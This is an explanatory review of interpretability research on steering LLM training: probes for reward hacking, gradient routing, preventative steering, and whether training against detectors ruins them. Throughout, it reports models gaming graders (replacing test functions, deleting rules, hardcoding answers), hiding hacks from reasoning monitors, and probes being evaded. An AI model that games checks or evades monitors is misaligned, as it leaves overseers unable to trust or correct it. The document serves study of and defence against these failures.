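Checking such predictions requires a realistic training run, and outsiders rarely have the materials for one. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes Olmo 3's checkpoints, preference dataset (Dolci), training recipes and evaluation suite. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher and one of the study's main authors, told Ai2 that with these materials the team "didn't have to guess" which part of the process had caused an effect, because it could change one part and measure the result.

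Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its responses before and after DPO. They then checked the change in each group of features against the prediction. The version that starts from features had an R² of 0.9, meaning its predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes. The version that starts from prompts had an R² of 0.58. Its task is harder because one kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

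The 0.9 is less impressive than it looks because the predictions and measurements came from the same autoencoder, and the test prompts came from Dolci. Results on separate benchmarks are more convincing. The method predicted that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards, and after training the model complied with more harmful requests. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so training had made it more compliant in general, which was only partly a fault.

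According to Ai2, the researchers traced part of the problem to individual examples in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. Some of these requests asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story or a hypothetical scenario. Anyone could have found these examples by reading the dataset, but they were scattered among hundreds of thousands of others.

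The prompt version revealed behaviours that few people would have thought to test for. After DPO, the model was more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. It was also more flattering about speculative physics, better at naming the benchmark a question came from, and more likely to give invented links on sensitive subjects.

Fixing these problems was harder than predicting them. Bhalla and colleagues tried to restore the safeguards in four models with roughly 7 to 70 billion weights. The most consistent method subtracted a concept's score from the reward, which means the model was trained on the interpretability reading itself. Filtering the data could stop a model from learning a behavior but could not teach it the opposite behavior.

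In a separate experiment on an older model, OLMo 2 7B, Goodfire changed only the data. During DPO, the model had learned to comply with certain harmful requests that it used to refuse. Retraining it without the examples that a probe flagged reduced this behaviour by 63% and didn't hurt general performance. Swapping the labels on those examples instead reduced it by 78%, presumably because the model then learned to refuse from the same pairs that had taught it to comply. The probe did better than a language model that judged the examples, at a tenth of the cost, excluding the probe's training.

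Narrow behaviours were harder to remove. The best available fix reduced all four odd behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. For the fan fiction, the researchers removed the offending preference examples by searching for telltale text, but DPO still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They then found many more similar stories in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage of training. DPO had probably amplified a behaviour the model already had, so a developer who screens only the last dataset can find the right examples and still fail to remove it.

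When the researchers filtered the data with a linear probe for one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model also used fewer emojis and tables, because the probe had learned to detect decorated text in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the formatting overall. DeepMind's team had found that such features lose information that an ordinary probe keeps, but here their narrowness was partly an advantage.

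Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own summary of the research, says that it can "accurately predict" which behaviours training will strengthen or suppress. That description is fair for widespread behaviours but overstates the accuracy for rare ones, which developers are also most likely to overlook.

### Detecting reward hacking during a run

In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model produces its own training examples, so developers can screen less in advance and have to examine the model's attempts during the run. If a rewarded attempt exploited a bug in the grader, the update strengthens that exploit as much as it does the legitimate solutions.

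Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes that detect such tricks. The researchers first measured how common reward hacking was in three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three standard benchmarks for agents, and found it in 50–96% of attempts. Their count included copying solutions from memory against instructions, which most people would call cheating. It also included recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which OpenAI would call only metagaming unless the model acted on it. The share of attempts in which a model gained something by cheating could therefore be lower.

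To find a signal inside the models, the researchers took simple synthetic examples of code and subtracted average activations, a method similar to the one used to build a persona vector. They then looked for ordinary internet text that activated the resulting direction most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described a program that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back, and hid information in an almost invisible signal for later use. These passages share little with the code examples except the idea of gaming a measure, so the direction probably represents something like that idea.

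This is weaker than the title's claim that models "know" when they are cheating, because both passages describe cheating by someone else. A model that reads about a hack, or warns a user against one, might activate the same direction, and a useful probe has to distinguish those cases from a model carrying out a hack.

Goodfire reports that its probes detect the signal "quite effectively", generalise well beyond their training data, and catch cases missed by language models monitoring the chain of thought.

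The probes' clearest advantage is that a linear probe adds almost nothing to the model's computation, while a monitor as large as the model would roughly double it. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's investigation of its security incidents involved 481 million transcripts. At 2,000 tokens each, that is nearly a trillion tokens.

At that volume, a probe that wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand would raise about 481,000 false alarms. Developers looking for reward hacking could tolerate that if it is anywhere near as common as Goodfire found, because most alarms would still be right. But if they were looking for something as rare as a break-in, almost every alarm would be false.

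Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause a run while a hack is in progress, and to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. The second use seems especially promising. If most attempts at a task set off the probe, the task is probably flawed, and fixing it removes the reward for cheating, even in attempts the probe missed. Goodfire is still studying how much these measures reduce reward hacking.

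A small experiment from 2026 gives a reason for caution about the value of probes. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to work out sums, with a deliberate bug in the grading program. The program also accepted the result of ignoring every minus sign, so for 25 − 12 − 18 it would accept 55 as well as −5. At first the model never ignored the minus signs, so training could not reinforce doing so. A later version used longer sums and a prompt that gave the wrong answer as a hint, along with an example of copying it. Within about five training steps the model copied the hint every time, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

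A linear probe detected the copying almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random hacked answer higher than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. But simply comparing the answer with the hint in the prompt worked every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the model began writing, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was only 0.565.

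The author next tried to produce a less visible hack by making the grader require several lines of working. The model learned to do the sums rather than write false steps leading to the hinted answer, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. In this set-up, every hack that appeared was obvious from the output.

One tiny model and a few single runs are weak evidence about large agents, which attempt far more complicated tasks and can find tricks that this model never would. The experiment does show that a high detection score is of little value by itself when a program can check the answer. Probes are more useful where no such check exists, such as when the finished program from a long coding session passes its tests and a developer needs to know how the agent got it to pass. Goodfire's comparison with chain-of-thought monitors suggests that its probes help in such cases. A developer deciding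 whether to use them would also want to know how many of the same hacks would have been caught by a few simple checks on the agent's files and commands.

### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

OpenAI is about to try this kind of monitoring on its own models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce would examine its models from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Goodfire, which will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse models' internals, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Goodfire will share its findings primarily with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, and it will publish some of what it learns.

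According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer about a closer relationship. At the time, OpenAI staff were struggling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic, reportedly turned down an acquisition offer because it thought it could be more valuable in another role.

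Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism and says Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability.

The description seems accurate, but contract work may be what OpenAI needs here. Someone who finds a broken task halfway through a run is most useful if the people in charge hear about it immediately and fix it. But OpenAI will then be adjusting its training in response to Goodfire's readings, so a clean reading from the same tools at the end will be weaker evidence. METR could provide a more independent check. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures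 that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed, and it will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

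## Using internals to change what a model learns

A developer who sees a model learning the wrong thing can stop training and fix the data or the grader. A more ambitious approach is to change what the model learns while training continues, by intervening on its activations, gradients or reward.

As an alternative to open-loop training, Goodfire proposes correcting training as it runs, much as a thermostat measures the room and adjusts the heat. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, says this requires a way to observe what the model is learning and a way to control it. Splitting a gradient into labelled features is an early attempt at observation. Control is difficult because training tends to bypass the obvious interventions.

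### Why blocking a lesson fails

Consider again the model that learns arithmetic from texts in pirate talk. Suppose the texts call for one unit of pirate talk, and the model can produce it through two internal routes, with strengths a and b that both start at zero. In this invented example, the loss is

loss = (a + b − 1)²

The gradient is 2(a + b − 1) for both routes, so ordinary training raises a and b together until each reaches 0.5. If the developer deletes the gradient for a, b rises to 1, and the model talks like a pirate just as much as before. McGrath says that "gradient descent will always win", and a real network has far more than two routes.

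Now suppose the developer leaves both gradients alone but artificially adds one unit of pirate talk during training:

loss = (a + b + 1 − 1)²

The loss is zero from the start, so neither a nor b changes. When the developer removes the added unit, the model does not talk like a pirate. This is what Goodfire means by not fighting gradient descent. Deleting a gradient leaves the loss high, so training keeps pushing the weights toward other ways of lowering it. Supplying the trait from outside lowers the loss immediately, which leaves little pressure to build the trait into the weights.

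Something similar to the first case can happen when developers edit a finished model and then train it further. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested models whose weights had a steering direction built into them. Routine fine-tuning sometimes brought back the behaviour that the steering had suppressed, especially where the training data pushed towards it. The edit was still in the weights, so fine-tuning must have restored the behaviour without removing the edit. The experiments used only one dataset for each type of training, so it is unclear how strongly the data must push towards the behaviour to bring it back.

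Inoculation prompting, McGrath's favourite example of working with the gradient, doesn't involve model internals. If a coding environment rewards cheating, developers add a line to the training prompt saying that cheating is fine. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so the reward does not also teach it to ignore them. Developers drop the line after training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technique reduced the broader misalignment that grew out of reward hacking by 75–90% in one realistic training run. The technique can also leave behind unwanted behaviour that can be triggered later. In the paper's tests, some models that had been trained with a prompt describing a malicious assistant misbehaved again when told that they were not malicious.

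### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering supplies an unwanted trait through the activations instead of the prompt. Developers find a direction for the trait, such as a persona vector for flattery, and add it to the activations at one layer, with strength c, only during fine-tuning. Steering a finished model away from a trait instead subtracts the direction when the model is used.

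Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried the method on three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on data that taught either flattery or hallucination, which means stating false information as fact. Without steering, this raised the models' scores for the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The scores after training with the strongest steering (c = 3) were lower, but mostly still high:

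| Model | Flattery | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

In the pirate example, adding enough of the trait prevents the model from learning any of it. These results are far from complete prevention, perhaps because one direction at one layer captures only part of what the model learns from the data.

Earlier work had recommended preventative steering because it preserved models' general knowledge, and Tang and colleagues confirmed that it did. Within each series of runs, scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points. But the steering also changed how often models refused harmful requests. Steering with the hallucination vector cut the share of successful attacks on one safety benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4% on the smaller Qwen model and from 61% to 22% on Llama. Most of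 this drop came at steering strengths that had barely reduced hallucination.

The increase in refusals of harmful requests was unintended. Training on the hallucination data had weakened refusals, and the steering may have partly undone that damage. With the flattery vector, the effects were smaller and inconsistent. The larger Qwen model complied with 59% of unsafe requests on one benchmark, up from 42%, while its score on another improved slightly. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The large differences are a good reason to test more than the targeted trait and general ability after an intervention like this.

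Riché and colleagues compared several methods in nine set-ups where the training data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the data contained dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the aim was to teach the model to answer in French without making it generally harmful. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs among the existing methods. Preventative steering also worked in two cases where prompting struggles: an unfamiliar cipher that the model could not yet write, and hate speech that it refused to produce.

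Their own method replaces the vector with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they first train to produce the unwanted trait. They freeze the adapter, attach it for the rest of training, then remove it. The simplest version strongly suppressed unwanted traits but preserved less of the wanted ones. The margins of error were too wide to tell how much the adapters improved on preventative steering.

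The control experiments are more informative about the principle. A random adapter of the same size made almost no difference, and an adapter for an unrelated trait helped less than one for the right trait. Attaching the right adapter also lowered the loss at the start of training. We would expect this if the adapter works by accounting for part of the data, as the added unit of pirate talk does.

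### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes a direction away instead of adding one. For a direction v of length 1, it changes an activation to

h → h − (h · v)v

If h is (3, 2) and v is (0, 1), removing the component of h along v leaves (3, 0). The method also removes the component along v from the gradients. Developers can choose v with a sparse autoencoder or another tool that identifies concepts, and they remove it only during fine-tuning.

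Unlike deleting part of a gradient, removing the concept also forces the model to make its training predictions without it. If another explanation fits the data, the model will learn that one. Otherwise, training rewards the model for rebuilding the concept in a form that the removal misses, as in the pirate example.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a small model for clinical text, while blocking selected features from a sparse autoencoder. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The artefacts offered a misleading way to fit the data when a better one was available, whereas the model's task required the mortality features.

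In the nine set-ups, concept ablation had a worse average trade-off than preventative steering. This roughly fits the principle, since the training data taught the unwanted trait directly and removing a direction does not help the model fit those data. But results varied a lot between set-ups, and ablation should do better where the unwanted concept is a shortcut, as in the medical case. A developer therefore needs to know whether the task requires a concept, as well as where the model represents it.

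### Confining a lesson to removable parts

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for confining what a model learns from unwanted examples to a part of the network that developers can delete. Developers reserve that part and label the unwanted examples, then mask the gradients so that those examples update only the reserved part. After training, they set its weights to zero.

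Filtering out the labelled examples would be simpler, but the model would still learn from the unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues found that with routing, the reserved part of the network can also capture much of what the unlabelled examples teach, an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved part has learned to handle the labelled examples, it also lowers the loss on similar unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them.

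In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish. They routed the Spanish to a few reserved neurons and one attention head per layer, then deleted those parts. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model still knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

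Shilov and colleagues then used routing to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia. When they retrained the model on biology, the knowledge took 350 steps to return, compared with 50 for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps. Routing reduced the model's general performance by about as much as training with 5% less compute would have. The researchers measured only loss on biology articles, so they did not show that routing would remove a dangerous ability from a model large enough to have one.

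The experiments more relevant to controlling a model's aims involve reinforcement learning. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The training program could only sometimes detect which one the agent had reached, and the agent could see when its choice would be detected. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the ghost when observed but went to a nearby ghost when unobserved. Routing gave each destination its own part of the network, and the researchers could turn off the part for the ghost. Routing with oversight of 5% of squares did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight.

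Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, brought the idea to language models with up to 8 billion weights. They add two adapters to a model, one to retain and one to forget, and use a monitor to flag cheating. If g is the gradient from one attempt, the two adapters receive

retain = sum of g over unflagged attempts

forget = sum of g over unflagged attempts + 2 × sum of g over flagged attempts

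Suppose a in the pirate example is now the retained adapter, b is the forgotten adapter, and a monitor flags half of the pirate texts. The forgotten adapter then learns three times as fast as the retained one, and training stops with a at 0.25 and b at 0.75. Deleting b leaves half as much pirate talk as deleting one of two adapters that had learned equally from every text. To keep the retained adapter working alone, the researchers also train it without the forgotten one, usually on separate tasks that offer no opportunity to cheat.

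In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine numbers into a sum that reached a target. The model returned its solution and the program that tested it, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed. It could also delete the rule against using a number twice, or swap in an easier problem. The monitor detected only the cheat that replaced the test.

When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With routing, the model cheated openly in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after the researchers deleted the second adapter. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model on a version of the task where cheating was impossible. With the same two adapters but no routing, the cheating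 rate was still roughly 22%.

Ward and colleagues offer an explanation specific to reinforcement learning. The detectable trick still earned full reward, so discovering the undetectable ones would not have increased the model's reward, and they never spread. Absorption may have helped too, but the evidence for it in these experiments is weak.

In a separate test, they fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on coding sessions, labelling only a fifth of those that contained cheating. They then told it to cheat on 99 new tasks, and it never did. The original model cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. This shows how thoroughly the method can suppress a behaviour, but refusing an explicit instruction is not always desirable. They also trained only one model for each method.

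Gradient routing has drawbacks. The discarded adapter can pick up useful skills, which are lost with it, and models trained this way often did worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty. If the model comes to cheat on every attempt, it produces no honest attempts to learn from. Gradient routing shapes a model's internals without requiring anyone to interpret them. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the monitor read only the model's text, although a probe could do the flagging instead.

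### Rewarding answers that probes judge correct

Reinforcement learning from feature rewards depends more directly on interpretability, because its reward comes from probes. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), by Goodfire researchers, describes the method and uses it to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights.

Grading a long factual answer takes a lot of work, because a person or a capable model has to pick out every claim, search for evidence and decide whether the claim is true. The researchers do this once, to create training data for the probes, and then use the probes in place of the grader. This can work if the model's activations contain information about which of its claims are doubtful.

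Gemma answered about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model that could search the web, then identified the factual claims in the answers and checked them. One attention probe learned to locate claims in Gemma's activations, and another learned to estimate whether each claim was a hallucination. On answers held back from training, the second probe had an AUC of 0.94.

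When that probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Gemini also graded examples of these responses, and the researchers trained two more probes to predict its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections. In a good retraction, the model identifies the mistake and admits uncertainty. In a good correction, it must also supply an accurate replacement, which is harder, so the researchers adjusted the rewards during training to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60:40.

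The reward for a response is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma assigns the first two scores from the text. A response that scores 0.9, 1 and 0.8 receives their product, 0.72, while gibberish that gets a high probe score receives almost 0.

The probes read the response through a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can raise its score only by changing the text it writes, not by changing its activations. Training uses only the final score, and no gradient passes back through the probes to indicate which changes would fool them. The probes still worked after this training, though that may not hold for other probes or longer runs.

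The complete system, which took 32 samples for each flagged claim and used the probes to pick one, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer mistakes in the first place, 35 from inserted corrections making the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 from correcting or retracting the flagged mistakes themselves. The other versions tested help separate the effect of training from the effect of using the probes while the model was answering.

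| Version | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model without probes | 10% |
| Trained model with probes, but corrections kept outside the answer | 31% |
| Original model with probes and corrections in the answer | About 31% |
| Trained model with probes and corrections in the answer | 58% |

The trained model achieves only the 10% without the probes. The original model achieved about 31% without the new training, just by having the probes point out its doubtful claims. Training still added a good deal to the complete system, but the headline figure partly reflects the effect of monitoring a model in use.

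The probes also missed 44 of every 100 hallucinations the trained model produced. Of the 56 they caught, the model corrected about 12, retracted 20 and handled the other 24 badly.

The cost saving is less ambiguous. By the researchers' estimate, scoring the first 300 training steps using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, while the probes cost $3,818, about 90 times less. The probes also picked up information that Gemma could not express when asked. Given 256 responses from the original model to each flagged claim, choosing among them with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing with Gemma's own written ratings.

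The trained model hallucinated less while making about as many factual claims. Its answers contained an average of 63.4, compared with 63.6 before training and 59.1 with corrections inserted. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little; the largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Repeated corrections occasionally made an answer incoherent, and McGrath says that the model itself became incoherent if training went on too long.

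Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final results, using much the same prompts. If it consistently misjudged certain claims, the probes would learn the error and Gemini would grade it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Hallucination is a convenient first target because people can look up whether a claim is true, while deception is much harder to check. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said that with current understanding he would not recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive. McGrath would not yet use them to train any leading model, because that might spoil other developers' plans to use interpretability as an independent test.

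### Probes against reward hacking

A probe can also supply a penalty. *Steering RL Training*, a project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, compares several ways to stop a model from cheating on programming problems. A program scores each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), but the model can replace this function with its own version. Qwen3-4B almost never tried this before training. It had discovered the trick after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it cheated 79% of the time.

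The researchers trained a linear probe on the original model's activations to recognise cheating. They tried two ways of using it: subtracting a penalty from the reward of each flagged attempt, or excluding flagged attempts from the update. With the penalty, the probe classified only 80% of attempts correctly during training, yet none of the three runs learned to cheat. For comparison, the researchers applied a penalty using a 90% accurate detector, which they made by randomly flipping a tenth of a perfect detector's labels. One of those three runs learned to cheat, which brought the average cheating rate to 15%.

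It seems odd that the less accurate detector did better, but accuracy counts false alarms as well as missed cases, and only the missed cases make cheating pay. In these experiments, an honest wrong answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and a successful cheat earned 3.5. If a detector catches a share r of cheats and the penalty is P, cheating earns on average

3.5 − rP

If the detector catches 90% of cheats (r = 0.9) and the penalty is 3 (P = 3), the average reward for cheating is 0.8, which is still better than an honest failure. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the average to −0.1, but would also punish honest solutions more severely when the detector wrongly flagged them. The probe may have missed fewer cheats than the 90% detector, or it may have picked up early signs of cheating that the labels did not count, but the published results don't show which.

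The probe penalty also harmed the model's programming ability less than a penalty from a language model acting as judge. This comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that the researchers ran without reasoning to save money. The judge caught 85–95% of the cheats but was only about 50% accurate overall, so it punished many honest solutions.

Screening was less reliable than a penalty. The model learned to cheat in one of three runs with the probe and two of three with the judge. Removing a flagged attempt takes away its reward but does not discourage cheating, so undetected cheats still teach the model to cheat. In the probe run where the model learned to cheat, screening eventually discarded more than half of the attempts, and missed cheats dominated the rest.

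A minority of runs showed signs of evasion. In one run with the judge, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much worse at assessing long answers. In the failed run with the probe, the undetected cheats tended to have more code comments, some of them inaccurate. Another model identified this pattern from samples, and the researchers did not test whether the comments caused the probe to fail.

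The probe penalty succeeded here, while the penalty in Ward and colleagues' experiment taught the model to cheat undetected. The most likely reason is that the two detectors made different kinds of mistakes. Ward and colleagues' monitor missed every instance of two tricks, so a model could avoid the penalty completely by switching to one of them. If the probe had a similar blind spot, the model did not find it in 200 steps. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where penalties fail and did not measure how common such tasks are. A developer can check whether a detector misses known tricks, but it may still miss a new one.

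## Whether training on a detector ruins the detector

Penalizing models during training when a probe detects cheating has stopped some small models from cheating, but many safety researchers think developers should never train on a probe's readings. A model can avoid the penalty by no longer misbehaving, or by misbehaving in a way the probe misses. The probe stops flagging the model in both cases, so developers who relied on it can't tell which has happened.

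Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), states this worry as a rule. A model produces an output X by a method M, and developers use a technique T to find out what M is. They may train on X but never on M or T, because training on T teaches the model to defeat T. He quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

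The rule is hard to keep because any use of a reading that affects this model or a later one applies some pressure. Mowshowitz quotes a joke by the researcher davidad in which Frog puts a model's reasoning in a box that no gradient can enter, and Toad points out that "there is still selection pressure".

The best early evidence concerned written reasoning, not activations. For OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), researchers trained a model on coding tasks and lowered its reward when a second model found signs of cheating in its reasoning. A small amount of this training made the model more capable without making it cheat more. With further training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. In a simpler task that OpenAI had made easy to cheat on, the penalised model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but it still cheated fairly often and the monitor did not catch it. OpenAI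 advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning of their leading models.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google later found the same effect in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning by accident. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

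| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that go with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks the model never mentioned | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause.

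The three figures together show how misleading a simple count could have been. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, which is only a rough guess, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. But anyone tracking the vocabulary would have thought that hacking had dropped by more than half. The written reasoning still had some use, since the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks.

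Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for the same kind of error as Google's and warns that such leaks can make a developer's own evaluations badly misleading. A company that intends to keep a measurement out of training can still fail, so it needs a way to check that it has succeeded.

Penalties on reasoning do not always have this effect. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to predict when they will. They separate the reward for the final output from the reward for the reasoning text, and ask whether honest reasoning could earn both. If developers reward a model for reasoning in capital letters, it can write "I AM GOING TO HACK THE UNIT TESTS" without losing any reward, so the reasoning stays informative.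 If hacking earns a reward but writing about hacking is penalized, a model that hacks cannot describe the hack accurately and score well on both. They call such rewards "in conflict".

Researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks, code backdoors and a sequence of coin flips. Monitors lost their ability to follow the models' reasoning only when the rewards conflicted. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to satisfy, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no damage. Google's accident fits the theory well, because hacking was still rewarded. A developer who fixed the broken graders first would remove both the incentive to hack and the conflict between rewards.

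### A probe in the loss and a probe in the reward

With activations, the effect of a penalty also depends on how it enters training. One option is to add the probe's score to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ p(h), where p(h) = σ(w · h + b)

The training program then calculates how p changes with each number in the activation h, and adjusts the network's weights to lower p. Suppose h = (2, 3), w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and the second number in h drives the misbehaviour. The probe's score is σ(2), or 0.88. If training shifts the first number to −2, the score falls to 0.12, but the second number is still 3. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that gradient descent will usually make a shift like this, since it is far easier than rebuilding the many parts of a network that produce a complicated behaviour.

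The other option is to subtract the score from the reward in reinforcement learning. If π(y) is the probability that the model produces attempt y, the average reward is Σ π(y)R(y). Training needs to know how this changes with the weights. Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, the gradient is

Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R ∇log π]

Here R is the task reward minus λ times the probe's score. R is only a number that multiplies ∇log π, the direction that makes the attempt's tokens more probable. A high probe score makes the whole attempt less likely in future, but the update contains no information about how the model could have written the same text with different activations.

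The derivation assumes that the reward R does not depend on the model's weights. If the probe reads the model being trained, R does depend on them, and the full gradient has a second term, E[∇R]. That term would push the weights directly toward fooling the probe, but policy gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, leave it out. If the probe reads a frozen copy, as in Goodfire's work on hallucination, the term is zero.

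*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* adds that reinforcement learning amplifies behavior that is already present, and that at this stage honest attempts are much more common than undetected hacks. If 16 of 32 attempts at a task are hacks, a probe that catches 95% of hacks will miss about one, so nearly all the attempts that escape the penalty are honest.

This is a good reason to use the probe in the reward rather than the loss, but it offers only limited protection. Reinforcement learning is designed to improve outcomes that have no usable gradient. It can train models to prove theorems, for example, even though no gradient runs from a proof's correctness back to the model's weights. If some way of hacking earns the full reward and escapes the probe, training will reinforce it whenever the model tries it.

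Even a very rare hack can spread this way. Suppose the model produces an undetected hack once in 10,000 attempts, and each update uses 1,000 attempts. The hack then appears about once every ten updates. If the extra reward doubles the hack's odds every 20 updates, it becomes as common as honest work after about 13 doublings, or roughly 270 updates. A probe could rule this out only if it caught every hack the model produced, however long training went on.

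The two arguments are compatible. Rotating every direction in a model's activations and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would stop a probe from working, but the model would write exactly the same text. A reward doesn't directly push training towards such changes, but it does push the model towards different text, some of which may come with activations that the probe scores as harmless.

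### What happened to the probes in the Obfuscation Atlas

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) tested this on a coding task where reward hacking arises without being prompted. The model had to write a Python function and could see the test that would score it. It could solve the problem or hardcode the expected answer. The reward also favoured short solutions, which made hardcoding the best strategy. The researchers subtracted a deception probe's score from the reward and varied the strength of both this penalty and the KL penalty.

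Some models stayed honest, while others kept cheating but stopped triggering the probe. By the end of training, the cheating models often scored lower on the probe than the honest ones did. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that stronger penalties of both kinds made honesty much more likely in all four models tested. When the penalties were strong enough, the honest models passed all their tests as often as models that never had a reason to cheat.

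The researchers also found that general deception probes, trained on material unrelated to coding, worked much less well after reinforcement learning. Their AUC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Below 0.5, a probe tends to score honest attempts as more deceptive than hacks. This happened even when no probe was used in training, and adding a probe penalty did not make it worse. The drop is an example of representation drift, in which a model changes how it encodes a concept as it learns.

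A new probe trained on examples from the coding task still detected hardcoding perfectly (AUC 1.00). The activations still contained the information, but no longer along the direction for deception. The share of responses that described hardcoding as acceptable had risen from 10–40% to 45–65%, so perhaps the model had come to treat hardcoding as a legitimate way to do the task. In that case, the old probes may still have been measuring something like deception, which was no longer a reliable sign of hardcoding for developers who wanted to find it.

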